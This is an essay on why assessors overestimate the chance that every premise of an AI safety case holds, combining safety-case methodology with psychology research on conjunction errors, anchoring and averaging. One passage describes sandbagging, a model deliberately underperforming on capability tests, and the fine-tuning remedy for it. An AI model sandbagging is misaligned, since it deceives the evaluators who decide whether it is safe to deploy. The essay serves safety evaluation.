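# Overestimating the chance that every premise of a safety argument holds

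## Safety arguments in which every premise must be true

People tend to overestimate the chance that several conditions will all hold. This bias matters for any conclusion that needs every one of its premises, including the conclusions of many arguments for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). In these arguments, a developer makes a handful of claims about a model and its tests, and concludes from all of them together that the model is safe to release. When each claim looks solid on its own, it is easy to overestimate how likely they are to all be true. Seven claims that each have a 95% chance of being true may have only about a 70% chance of all being true.

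The 70% in that example is a *joint probability*, the probability that several conditions all hold. The 95% is a *component probability*, the probability of one condition taken alone.

### Safety cases and the people who judge them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from heavy industry. Britain's nuclear sector formally introduced it in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and carmakers, hospitals and others later took it up. Before that, engineers in fields such as energy and transport mostly showed that a product was safe by following design rules, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not make developers think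 through the safety of the whole system. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer defines "safe enough", presents the argument and evidence, and states the conditions under which the argument applies.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their policies for managing severe risks. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have left out part of the method used in other industries. Aerospace engineers build the safety case for an engine from the first design decisions onwards, whereas AI developers mostly wait until the model is finished and then argue that nothing dangerous turned up in tests. If they are right, AI safety cases depend heavily on a few premises about the tests.

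The developer usually writes the safety case. Someone inside or outside the company then reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend three rounds of challenge: by the team that wrote the case, by colleagues who had no part in it, and by third parties. Everyone in these roles has to judge how far to believe the argument. Here, "assessor" means anyone who makes that judgment, including an AI model.

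### What an inability argument needs

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. For this argument to hold, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires that the system be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument relies on safeguards around a system that might be dangerous without them.

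Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues noted in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments in late 2024. Clymer and colleagues expected control arguments to replace these as models became more powerful. Control arguments would still face the difficulty with joint probabilities, because they must show that neither the users nor the model can get round the safeguards, which requires much the same premises.

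The usual evidence that a model can't do something dangerous is a set of tasks that it failed. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) presents such an argument for hacking. A developer needs several further claims to conclude from the failed tasks that the model also lacks the ability in the real world.

The tests have to cover the relevant threat. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, works out how someone could use the model to cause the harm and designs tasks that stand in for the difficult steps. If the team overlooks a route, the model's failure on the tasks may provide no evidence about that route. Balesni and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to check that such a list of threats is complete. The tasks must also be realistic enough that failure in the test predicts failure outside it, which is hard to arrange for work that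 takes a long time or involves other people.

The developer must also have tested the model at its most capable. A model that fails a task when given a plain instruction may succeed with extra software around it (*scaffolding*) or after further training on examples of the task (*fine-tuning*). These techniques improve quickly, and results often depend on how much effort a developer puts into them, so it is hard to tell when a developer has done enough.

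The model may also have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The main proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of excellent work on nearly identical tasks, which should make incompetence hard to fake. Balesni and colleagues list three premises that this remedy depends on. The model must be unable to resist the training. The examples must come from a source at least as capable as the model at its best. The examples must also show methods that suit the model. A model that is good at solving physics problems by simulation, for instance, could look weak if every training example derives the answer mathematically. The premise that the model did not hide its ability therefore depends on three others, and the safety argument's remaining premises would probably divide in the same way if examined closely.

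Finally, it must be true that later tools will not add the missing skill. People keep inventing scaffolding and prompting methods after a model is released. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow a margin for one year of expected improvement from such methods and require a new safety case once progress uses it up.

The argument requires all these claims to be true. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, to an inability argument. Under that method, if a doubt about one premise remains after investigation, assessors mark the premise "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, including the claim that the system is safe. They use "false" only for claims they have reason to think untrue. For example, if the red team missed a threat, the model may still be harmless, perhaps because it is also bad at carrying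 out that threat, but the developer no longer has an argument that the model is harmless.

If the premises of a safety argument entail its conclusion, the probability of the conclusion is at least as high as the probability that all the premises are true. Any further confidence in the conclusion has to come from reasons outside the argument. An assessor who overestimates the joint probability of the premises therefore overestimates the support the argument gives, whether or not the system turns out to be safe.

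### How the single probabilities combine

The exact way to get a joint probability is the product rule. Take the probability of the first premise, multiply it by the probability of the second given that the first holds, multiply that by the probability of the third given that the first two hold, and carry on to the end. For three premises:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

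This rule always holds. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of some doesn't change the probability of the others, each conditional probability equals the unconditional one, and the rule simplifies to P(A) × P(B) × P(C).

The probability that every claim in an argument is true can depend heavily on whether the claims are independent. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with three claims whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. If the claims are independent, the joint probability is 0.61. If the second claim's probability rises to 0.89 when the first is true, and the third's rises to 0.95 when the first two are true, the joint probability is 0.76.

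The premises of an inability argument are unlikely to be independent. Barrett and colleagues observe that different parts of a safety case may share a budget, a team and research insights. A hurried team, for example, might both miss a threat and test the model too lightly. When failures cluster like this, the probability that every premise holds is higher than the product of their individual probabilities.

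Assessors rarely know how strongly the premises are linked. Even so, the probabilities of the individual premises limit the probability that all of them hold to a range. The easiest way to find the lower end of that range is to consider the chance that at least one premise fails. Either every premise holds or at least one fails, so the two probabilities add up to one. Someone who gives a 70% chance that every premise holds is also giving a 30% chance that at least one fails.

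A premise's *doubt* is one minus its probability. The chance that at least one premise fails is at most the sum of the doubts, because that sum counts every possible failure, and counts some twice if two premises can fail at once. So the joint probability is at least one minus the sum of the doubts. This is the *sum-of-doubts* value, and if the doubts add up to more than one, the lower limit is zero. The joint probability also cannot exceed the lowest component probability, because the weakest premise holds whenever all the premises hold.

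The philosopher Dorothy Edgington illustrates both limits in *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995). She imagines two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lying lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, and their overlap stands for the probability that both are true. The matches must overlap by at least 0.7, because together they are 1.7 long and the box is only 1. They can't overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match.

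The same reasoning applies to seven premises at 0.95 each. If they are independent, the joint probability is 0.95^7, or about 0.70. If no two premises can fail together, their failure probabilities of 0.05 add up to 0.35, and the joint probability is 0.65. If the premises always fail together, the chance of any failure is only 0.05, and the joint probability is 0.95. Any value between 0.65 and 0.95 is also possible.

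| Component probabilities | Lower limit | If independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Seven at 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Twenty at 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The upper limit stays the same in the last two rows while the other figures fall. An assessor who looks only at how good each premise is will see no difference between an argument with seven premises and one with twenty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the general result that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can be as great as the total uncertainty of its premises, so each additional uncertain premise raises that maximum.

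Edgington uses the lottery paradox to show that premises can actually reach the lower limit. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "this ticket won't win" is almost certainly true of each ticket, but it cannot be true of all of them. Because only one ticket can win, the small chances of being wrong about each ticket never overlap, and they add up to one. She also discusses the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes every statement in her book but is sure that the book contains a mistake somewhere. A careful developer could be in the same position, with good grounds for believing each premise of a long safety case and for expecting one of them to be wrong.

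All of this applies only to premises the argument needs. If either of two premises would be enough, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a tighter limit on the conclusion's uncertainty, in which each premise's uncertainty is given half weight. Bloomfield and Rushby think claims in a safety case often back each other up in a similar way, and they no longer recommend the plain product or the sum of doubts for general use.

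### Three yardsticks for an estimate that is too high

To call a joint estimate too high, one has to compare it with something, and there are three candidates.

One way to judge whether someone's confidence is too high is to compare it with the true frequency. Barrett and colleagues describe a forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in twenty. If that record is a fair guide to the future, 95% is the right confidence in the next prediction. Experimenters can set up tasks where the right answer is known, for example by drawing coloured balls from urns with known contents and asking for the chance that all seven are red. Nobody has a comparable record for safety cases, because each one concerns a new system and a false premise may never be discovered. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat confidence in a claim as a subjective probability, a considered degree of belief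 that can't be measured directly by counting past cases.

A joint estimate can also be higher than the assessor's own component and conditional estimates imply. Comparing the two tests only consistency, so an assessor who greatly overestimates every premise but multiplies correctly will pass. Suppose an assessor rates seven premises at 0.95 each and their joint probability at 0.85. If the premises are independent, their joint probability is only 0.70, so 0.85 is a large overestimate. But the assessor may believe that the premises tend to be true or false together. If each premise after the first has a probability of 0.98 given that the earlier ones hold, the product rule gives 0.84, which is close to the assessor's 0.85. Without the conditional estimates, a critic has to assume something about dependence before calling 0.85 a mistake.

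The conjunction rule states that the probability that several things are all true cannot exceed the probability of any one of them, whether or not they are independent. An assessor who gives 0.95 for one premise and 0.97 for all seven together has therefore made a *conjunction error*. The rule detects only estimates that exceed the probability given to the least likely premise. An estimate of 0.94 would not break it, although that estimate would be 0.24 too high if the premises were independent and each had a probability of 0.95.

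## How much people overestimate joint probabilities

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, tested which outcomes people think are more likely by letting them choose between bets instead of asking for a number. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back after each draw. Most people preferred the seven draws, even though the chance of seven reds is 0.9^7, or about 0.48, slightly worse than the 0.50 chance of the single draw.

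Another bet paid out if the person drew red at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles. The chance of winning was 0.52, yet most people preferred the single draw, which had a 0.50 chance. This is the same mistake, because the bet loses only if all seven marbles are white, and each draw has a 90% chance of being white. People who overestimate the chance of seven whites in a row will underestimate the chance of at least one red.

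These choices show the direction of the error but not its size. Someone who prefers the run of reds might give it a 51% or an 85% chance. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) describes a 1969 experiment by Paul Slovic that has the same limitation. People were much keener to play a gamble that needed four events to happen than one that needed a single event, although both had the same chance of paying out.

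*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) summarises a 1976 study in which Robert Wyer asked people to estimate probabilities. He told them, for instance, that people rarely have attribute A and usually have attribute B, then asked for the chance that someone has A, has B, and has both. Their joint estimates rose and fell closely with the product of their own component estimates, but were consistently higher than that product. Wyer had no true frequencies to compare with, and his comparison assumes that people thought of the two attributes as independent.

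### Estimates compared with known probabilities

Nilsson and colleagues wanted a task with a right answer, so they showed 29 students at the University of Basel five coloured boxes of marbles on a screen. Most of the students had taken a statistics course. Each box held solid and striped marbles, and the share of solid ones ranged from 20% to 95%. The students watched 40 marbles come out of each box, in exactly the same proportions as inside it. They then estimated the chance of single draws, such as a solid marble from the black box, and of pairs of draws from two different boxes. They then watched another 40 marbles per box and repeated their estimates. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus.

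In the first round, the students overestimated the probabilities of single draws by 0.03 on average and those of pairs by 0.18. In the second round, the errors were 0.04 and 0.17. The extra marbles hardly changed the overestimation, but they helped the students rank the pairs, raising the correlation between their joint estimates and the true probabilities from 0.41 to 0.62. If assessors are like these students, more evidence about each premise will help them tell a stronger argument from a weaker one, but their joint estimates will still be too high.

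The average error for single draws is small because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. The students put the chance of a solid marble at about 0.83 for each of the two 95% boxes and at 0.32 for the 20% box. Someone who multiplied 0.83 by 0.83 would get 0.69 for two solid marbles from the 95% boxes, far below the true 0.90. The joint error of 0.18 is an average over 20 pairs, so it doesn't show how the students did on pairs of very likely draws, which are most like a good safety argument.

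Fischhoff recruited people through a student newspaper in Oregon and showed them drawings of three spinners, each a circle with a black sector and an arrow. He asked them to estimate the chance that all three arrows would land in the black. When each spinner was half black, the average answer was 0.34, but the correct answer is 0.125. He compared his results with those of Bar-Hillel and of an earlier experiment by Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971).

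| Three events, each with probability | True joint probability | Fischhoff | Cohen and colleagues | Bar-Hillel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.34 | 0.30 | |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.08 | | |

The three experiments gave similar results. Fischhoff also tried several ways of presenting the problem. Some people imagined winning $100 if the arrows on all three spinners landed in the black. Others imagined spinning the arrows one after the other, or saw plain percentages with no spinners. In another version, the spinners stood for the chances that a landfill would leak, that the chemicals would reach someone, and that the person would fall ill. None of these changes had a consistent effect. It also didn't matter whether the person at risk was the participant or a stranger. This is evidence against wishful thinking as the cause, although all the stakes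 were imaginary.

To test whether people understand joint probabilities and only struggle to put small ones into numbers, Fischhoff gave them three blank spinners and asked them to colour these so that a player would have a 25% chance of landing on black with all three. They coloured roughly 40% of each spinner, which gives a chance of about 6%.

Like Bar-Hillel, he found the opposite error with "at least one" events, whose probability people underestimated. People looked at twelve single spinners and estimated the chance that at least one arrow would land in the black. Their average answer was 0.67, but their own estimates for the single spinners implied 0.996. In effect, they gave twelve misses in a row a 33% chance, when their estimates implied 0.4%. Safety assessors could easily make the same mistake if they ask whether anything in a long argument is likely to be wrong.

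In *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025) showed 162 people a jar of 90 blue and 10 yellow balls and asked for the chances of various results from three draws, with the ball put back each time. People overestimated every combination except the most likely, three blues, which has a true probability of 0.73. They rated "blue, blue, yellow" only about 15 percentage points less likely than three blues, when the true gap is 65 points. Some may have thought the yellow ball could come at any point, but the true gap would then still be 49 points.

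Abel and colleagues were mainly interested in mood. People who said they felt in control and influential gave less extreme estimates than others. Their estimates were lower for three blues and higher for the unlikely combinations, but by only a few percentage points. A second experiment, in which 119 people first wrote about situations that made them feel either powerful or powerless, produced the same pattern.

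Three blues is the combination most like a short safety argument, because each of its conditions is very likely. People did not overestimate it, so the bias may be weak or absent when a few likely conditions have to hold. Bar-Hillel's bet used the same 90% chance for each draw, but it needed seven draws, and most people treated the run as likelier than it was. The number of conditions may therefore matter a lot, because each extra one lowers the true joint probability and people don't seem to lower their estimates enough.

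### Conjunction errors among students and experts

Most research on joint probabilities has counted conjunction errors rather than measured how far people's estimates are from the truth. The best-known example is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which describes Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

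Tversky and Kahneman also gave 103 hospital doctors short case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. In one case, a woman had a blood clot in her lungs. The list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. When both options were listed, the doctors ranked the combination above the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time on average, and at least 73% of the time for every problem. When the researchers showed another 24 doctors that they had made this error, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

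At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, 115 people, most of them professional analysts, gave probability estimates. One group's average estimate was 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group's average was 0.47% for the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. This was more than three times as high, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The difference was smaller for a question about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, where the average was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

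These results are good evidence that people who know a subject still make the error, but they are little help in estimating its size. The doctors only ranked symptoms, so we can't tell whether they thought the pair was slightly or much more likely than one symptom alone. The forecasters gave probabilities, but the events were so unlikely that tripling the estimate added only a third of a percentage point.

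Counting conjunction errors can also make the problem look smaller than it is. In Fischhoff's experiment, the average answer of 0.34 for three half-black spinners does not break the conjunction rule, because it is lower than the 0.5 chance for each spinner, but it is nearly three times the correct answer of 0.125. People who rarely break the rule also overestimate. A little under half of the participants broke it on no more than two of twelve problems. For three spinners with a chance of 0.125 each, this group's average answer was 0.02, about ten times too high, while the group that broke the rule on nearly every problem averaged 0.17. On the problems with a joint probability of 0.125, however, the group that rarely broke the rule came close, averaging about 0.15.

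An average can mislead because the two groups differ so much. Most people in Fischhoff's experiment either almost always followed the rule or almost always broke it, and those who broke it on one kind of problem tended to break it on another. Among the Basel students, about half of the joint estimates were conjunction errors. An average therefore combines people who overestimate a lot with people who hardly overestimate, and a developer who relies on one or two assessors can't know in advance which kind those assessors are.

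### One-off events

The premises of a safety argument concern a particular model and a particular set of tests, so their probabilities aren't known in the way those of marbles and spinners are. *Naive probability* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2014) studied one-off events like these. It asked 42 people online about 16 pairs of real possibilities in politics, sport, science and other fields. On average, people gave the first event in a pair a 38% chance, the second 37%, and both together 29%.

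If the events had been independent, the product rule would give 14% for both, about half of what people said. But the researchers deliberately chose dependent events. The first event made the second more likely in half the pairs and less likely in the other half. If the first event has a 38% chance, a 29% chance of both requires the second to have about a 76% chance given the first, which is twice its average probability overall. That would be reasonable for some of the pairs where the first event made the second more likely, but it is hard to believe as an average over all the pairs. The joint estimates were therefore probably too high, though nobody can say exactly by how much.

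A firmer result is that on half of the trials, people's two component estimates and their joint estimate could not all be correct, however the events depended on each other. Not all of these were conjunction errors, because a joint estimate can also be impossibly low. But at least half the time, two thirds of the participants put their joint estimate between their two component estimates, which is a conjunction error because a joint probability can't be higher than the lower of its components.

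Fischhoff had tried something similar with events that people made up themselves. He asked 43 people to think of events with given probabilities, such as an international event with a 75% chance and a political event with a 25% chance. They then judged the chance that three of their events would all happen. For one set, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.35, the right answer is 0.13, but the average estimate was 0.32. That is about as far off as the estimates for spinners. Because people chose events that they thought fitted the stated probabilities, and were told to keep them unrelated, it is hard to attribute the result to hidden dependence between the events or disagreement about their individual probabilities.

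Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with one-off events, and causally linked events with events that had no causal link. She concluded that people use different strategies in different situations and that all of them lead to overestimation. If so, the bias probably persists when the conditions are claims about tests of an AI model.

Sports predictions are a useful test because they concern real events that people care about. *Linda versus World Cup* (Teigen, Martinussen and Lund, 1996) compared people's estimates of Norway's chances in three coming World Cup matches with answers to a version of the Linda problem that had three conditions. People made conjunction errors about football much less often than about Linda. They also made fewer errors on combinations of three football results than of two, but their estimates for three weren't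 necessarily more accurate. A third match lowers the true joint probability, so an estimate can avoid a conjunction error by staying below every single match's probability and still be further from the truth.

Betting experience does not seem to help. In *Overconfidence bias and conjunction fallacy in predicting outcomes of football matches*, Erceg and Galić (2013) asked 67 frequent bettors and 63 people who seldom or never bet to judge bets on one match and on two matches together. The frequent bettors made conjunction errors more often. Erceg and Galić also describe an earlier study by Nilsson and Andersson, in which people judged an unlikely or middling result to be more likely when it was combined with one or two nearly certain results. Adding another unlikely result did not have this effect. Similarly, if a safety case combines a weak premise with several well-supported ones, the strong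 premises may make the whole argument seem more likely to hold than the weak premise, even though it can't be.

### Whether people misread the question

Some psychologists think that many of these people made no mistake. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" has several meanings in everyday language, including "plausible" and "credible". People also expect the information given with a question to be relevant to it. The description of Linda is irrelevant if the question is whether a larger group contains a smaller one, so readers reasonably conclude that the researcher is asking something else, such as which answer makes the more believable story. "Feminist bank teller" is a sensible answer to that question.

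To test how people understand the word "probability" in the Linda problem, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the conjunction error. They then asked the students to explain the question to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases had a mathematical meaning, and 12 of the 15 who had made the error gave no mathematical paraphrase. The sample is small, and students might have paraphrased the word loosely even if they had understood it mathematically. Still, the result makes it risky to treat answers to the Linda problem as estimates of probability.

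Another suggestion is that people misread the options. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this by asking 62 of the doctors, after they had ranked the symptoms, whether they had taken a symptom on the list to be the patient's only one. Sixty said they had not. In another test, most people thought the tennis player Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set of a final but win the match than to lose the first set. The researchers then showed other students made-up match results and asked which descriptions fitted each one. Nearly all of these students understood that "lose the first set" includes matches that Borg goes on to win.

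Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word "probability" by offering students a bet on a die with four green and two red faces. Students would win $25 if a sequence of their choice came up somewhere in 20 rolls. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. Whenever the longer sequence comes up, the shorter one does too, so the shorter one is the better bet. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one. The extra green makes the sequence look more typical of a die that is mostly green. The students probably did not misread the bet, although interviews suggested that few had noticed that the longer sequence contained the shorter one.

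The marble experiments are even harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Bar-Hillel's participants only had to choose a bet. Nilsson and colleagues told their students that a probability of 0.28 meant the event would happen 28% of the time if the draws went on forever, and that a question about two marbles called for one judgment about the combined result. The students still overestimated joint probabilities by 0.17 to 0.18, though they had no story to interpret. Fischhoff's instructions explained that an answer of 0.006 meant six times in 1,000 spins. Hertwig and Gigerenzer may well be right about much of how people answer the Linda problem, but their objection explains little of the overestimation measured for simple chance events.

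If a developer asks a reviewer how probable it is that a safety argument holds, the reviewer may instead judge something else, such as how convincing the argument is. The reviewer's figure would then look like a joint probability but wouldn't be one.

### The size of the error and the gaps in the evidence

Average joint estimates in these experiments are roughly 0.1 to 0.2 too high for two or three conditions with middling or low probabilities. The error is a factor of about two for middling joint probabilities and 10 to 100 for very small ones, by Fischhoff's estimate. Abel and colleagues found no overestimation for three conditions with probabilities of 0.9 each.

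Neither the difference nor the ratio carries over easily to safety arguments, whose premises are supposed to be very likely. Suppose seven independent premises have a joint probability of 0.70 and an assessor estimates it at 0.85. The estimate is only about 1.2 times the true value, but the assessor has put the chance that at least one premise fails at 15% instead of 30%, and so has missed half the risk that the argument breaks down. An error of 0.15 matters more here than in the middle of the scale.

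None of the numerical estimates above come from a task with as many as seven likely conditions. Bar-Hillel's bet comes closest, but it shows only the direction of the error, not its size. Fischhoff's twelve spinners had many conditions, but their chances of missing varied widely, and some were well under one half. Anyone who applies a figure such as 0.18 to a safety case is therefore guessing that the error stays about the same when there are more premises and each is more likely.

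Experiments also mostly use independent events, because those have a clear right answer, while the premises of a safety argument are usually linked. Tversky and Kahneman found that a link between conditions can make errors more common. In their study, 58% of students thought it more likely that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, 29% made the same error. Premises that fit together into a convincing story may likewise make assessors more confident that all of them hold. Some of that extra confidence would be justified, though, if the premises do tend to be true together.

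The participants were mostly students who answered quickly and alone, with little at stake. Training in statistics had mixed results in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. When doctoral students in decision science ranked a long list of statements about Linda, 85% made the conjunction error. Only 36% of statistically trained graduate students made it when they rated the statements on a scale, in a version that made the comparison obvious. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) found that conjunction errors became less common when people could earn a little money for the right answer, and much rarer when people could consult each other, especially in groups of three. Consulting others is closer to how a review team works, but they counted only conjunction errors, so the joint estimates of such groups may still be too high.

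## Why joint estimates stay too close to the single ones

People often judge a combination to be more likely than one of its parts, even when they can't be judging by resemblance. The usual textbook explanation of this conjunction error in the Linda problem is that Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, and people judge resemblance instead of probability. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) describes experiments in which Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991) asked about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets. Nobody knows what a typical alien looks like, yet conjunction errors were as common as for Linda. They were also as common when a question combined a fact about Linda with a fact about an unrelated man. The error rate depended on how likely the two components were.

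An explanation of these overestimates has to cover how people derive a joint probability from the component ones. They might start from one component and adjust it too little, average the components, make random errors when they recall how often things happen, or treat each step as certain once they accept it.

### Starting from one number and adjusting too little

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed that people often estimate a number by starting from one they already have and adjusting it, usually by too little. They called this *anchoring*. In one demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated it. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Paying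 people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people estimate a joint probability by starting from the stated probability of a single event, the anchor, and adjusting it too little. In Bar-Hillel's bet on seven reds, people would start from the 90% chance of each draw, come down a little because there are seven draws, and stop well above the correct 48%. In the bet on at least one red, they would start at 10% and not go up far enough.

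A stronger claim is that people anchor on the *first* component. If they do, a developer who opens a safety case with its strongest premise will get a higher joint estimate than one who opens with the weakest. The best-known evidence for an order effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest, and the product of the first three is 336 in descending order but only 6 in ascending order.

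This is only indirect evidence about probabilities. The students knew that they had to multiply, which many people don't do with probabilities, and their anchor was probably a partial product rather than the first number. Bar-Hillel's bets can't show whether people anchor on the first component either, because every draw in a run had the same probability, so the first component was also the lowest, the highest and the average.

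A proper test needs components with unequal probabilities, with the less likely one coming first in some cases and second in others. Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, came close to this by giving 251 people 12 versions of a court case about a house sale. To win, the buyer had to prove two independent elements: that the seller knowingly made a false statement about something important, and that the buyer lost money by relying on it. Each version stated the probability of each element, such as 60% and 30%, and people judged how likely it was that the buyer had proved the whole case. The first element was less likely than the second in five versions and more likely in four. Irvine then worked out which simple rule came closest to each person's 12 answers.

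| Closest rule | People |
|---|---|
| Average of the two elements | 139 |
| Product | 21 |
| Lower element | 20 |
| First element | 16 |
| Higher element | 8 |
| Second element | 2 |
| No rule within 10 points on average | 45 |

Few people stayed close to the first number. Anyone who regularly moved less than a quarter of the way from it to the second would have been closest to the "first element" rule, and only 16 people were. Some of those who seemed to average may still have started at the first number, because moving halfway to the second gives the average. But if the first premise is an anchor, most people adjust quite far from it.

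Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, argue that people usually start from the lowest component probability. They think people learn this from experience. For example, a child who can only play football when two friends both turn up soon notices that playing mostly depends on the friend who rarely comes. They suggest that people then move up or down by a more or less random amount, and upward moves produce conjunction errors.

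They asked 80 students and staff at a university in north-west England about five people like Linda. Leaving aside answers that gave every event the same probability, 19% of the joint estimates exactly matched the lower component and only 3% the higher one. The statements came in random order, so people did not always read the lower component first. In a statistical analysis, the lower component predicted the joint estimate, and adding the higher one did not detectably improve the prediction.

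That analysis is weaker evidence than the exact matches, because the lower component also matters most when people multiply correctly. Other data suggest that the higher component also affects the joint estimate. Costello and Watts reproduce average estimates from an experiment that Fisk and Pidgeon published in 1996. In one scenario, people gave an event a probability of 0.26. They put its joint probability with a likely event (0.74) at 0.32, but with an unlikely event (0.27) at only 0.19. The events may have been linked in different ways, but people probably did not ignore the second event.

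Irvine mentions two other studies that support some form of anchoring. In a 1997 study by Doyle, people thinking aloud seemed to start from a number and subtract from it. Fan and colleagues compared several models in 2019, and their results suggested that people start from the lowest component probability. The evidence that people anchor on the lowest component is therefore better than the evidence that they anchor on the first, although only 20 of Irvine's participants stayed close to the lowest.

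### Averaging instead of multiplying

Nilsson and colleagues think that most people average the component probabilities and give the lower one more weight. For two components, where A is the less likely one, their formula is:

joint estimate = w × P(A) + (1 − w) × P(B)

The weight w can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and was set at 0.8. For two premises with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91. If the premises are independent, the correct answer is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so an assessor who averaged would put the chance that at least one premise fails at 9% instead of 14.5%.

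The average of two different numbers is higher than the lower one, so this formula produces a conjunction error whenever the two components differ. When they are equal, it gives their shared value, however low the true joint probability is.

In their marble experiments, Nilsson and colleagues checked whether this averaging formula or plain multiplication came closer to each student's joint estimates. In the first experiment, they left out students whose repeated answers to the same questions didn't agree. Averaging fitted better for 14 of 19 students in the first round and for 13 of 21 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, averaging fitted better for 18 of the 21 students who had to remember their component estimates, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see them on the screen. So a fair number of people do multiply, especially when the task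 is easier.

When some people average the probabilities and others multiply them, the group's mean estimate can look like anchoring. Fischhoff's average of 0.34 for three half-black spinners could arise because everyone started at 0.5 and adjusted too little toward the correct 0.125, or because 57% of people averaged and answered 0.5 while the rest multiplied correctly. The second explanation fits Fischhoff's finding that most people either nearly always broke the conjunction rule or hardly ever did.

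Irvine's results also support averaging, but with more equal weights. Few people's answers were closer to the "lower element" rule than to the simple average, as they would have been if people had given the lower element 80% of the weight. The 139 people in the averaging group typically answered within three or four points of the simple average. However, they may have thought the question was about the overall strength of the buyer's case, and averaging is a more sensible way to judge strength than to judge a joint probability.

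Juslin, Nilsson and Winman argued in a 2009 paper, summarised by Nilsson and colleagues, that averaging works well when people know the component probabilities only roughly. They simulated joint estimates from components that contained random errors. The averages correlated with the true joint probabilities as strongly as the products did, and the correlation was highest when the lower component had a weight of 0.8, however large the errors were. Averaging may also take less effort than multiplying, because a person only has to add a small part of the higher number to a large part of the lower one.

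A person who averages can therefore be good at picking the most likely of several combinations while giving them all too high a probability. A good ranking is enough to choose between options, but not to decide whether one is safe enough. The ranking can also be wrong when the options have different numbers of conditions. Two independent premises at 0.90 have a joint probability of 0.81, and seven at 0.92 have one of 0.56, but someone who averages will prefer the argument with seven.

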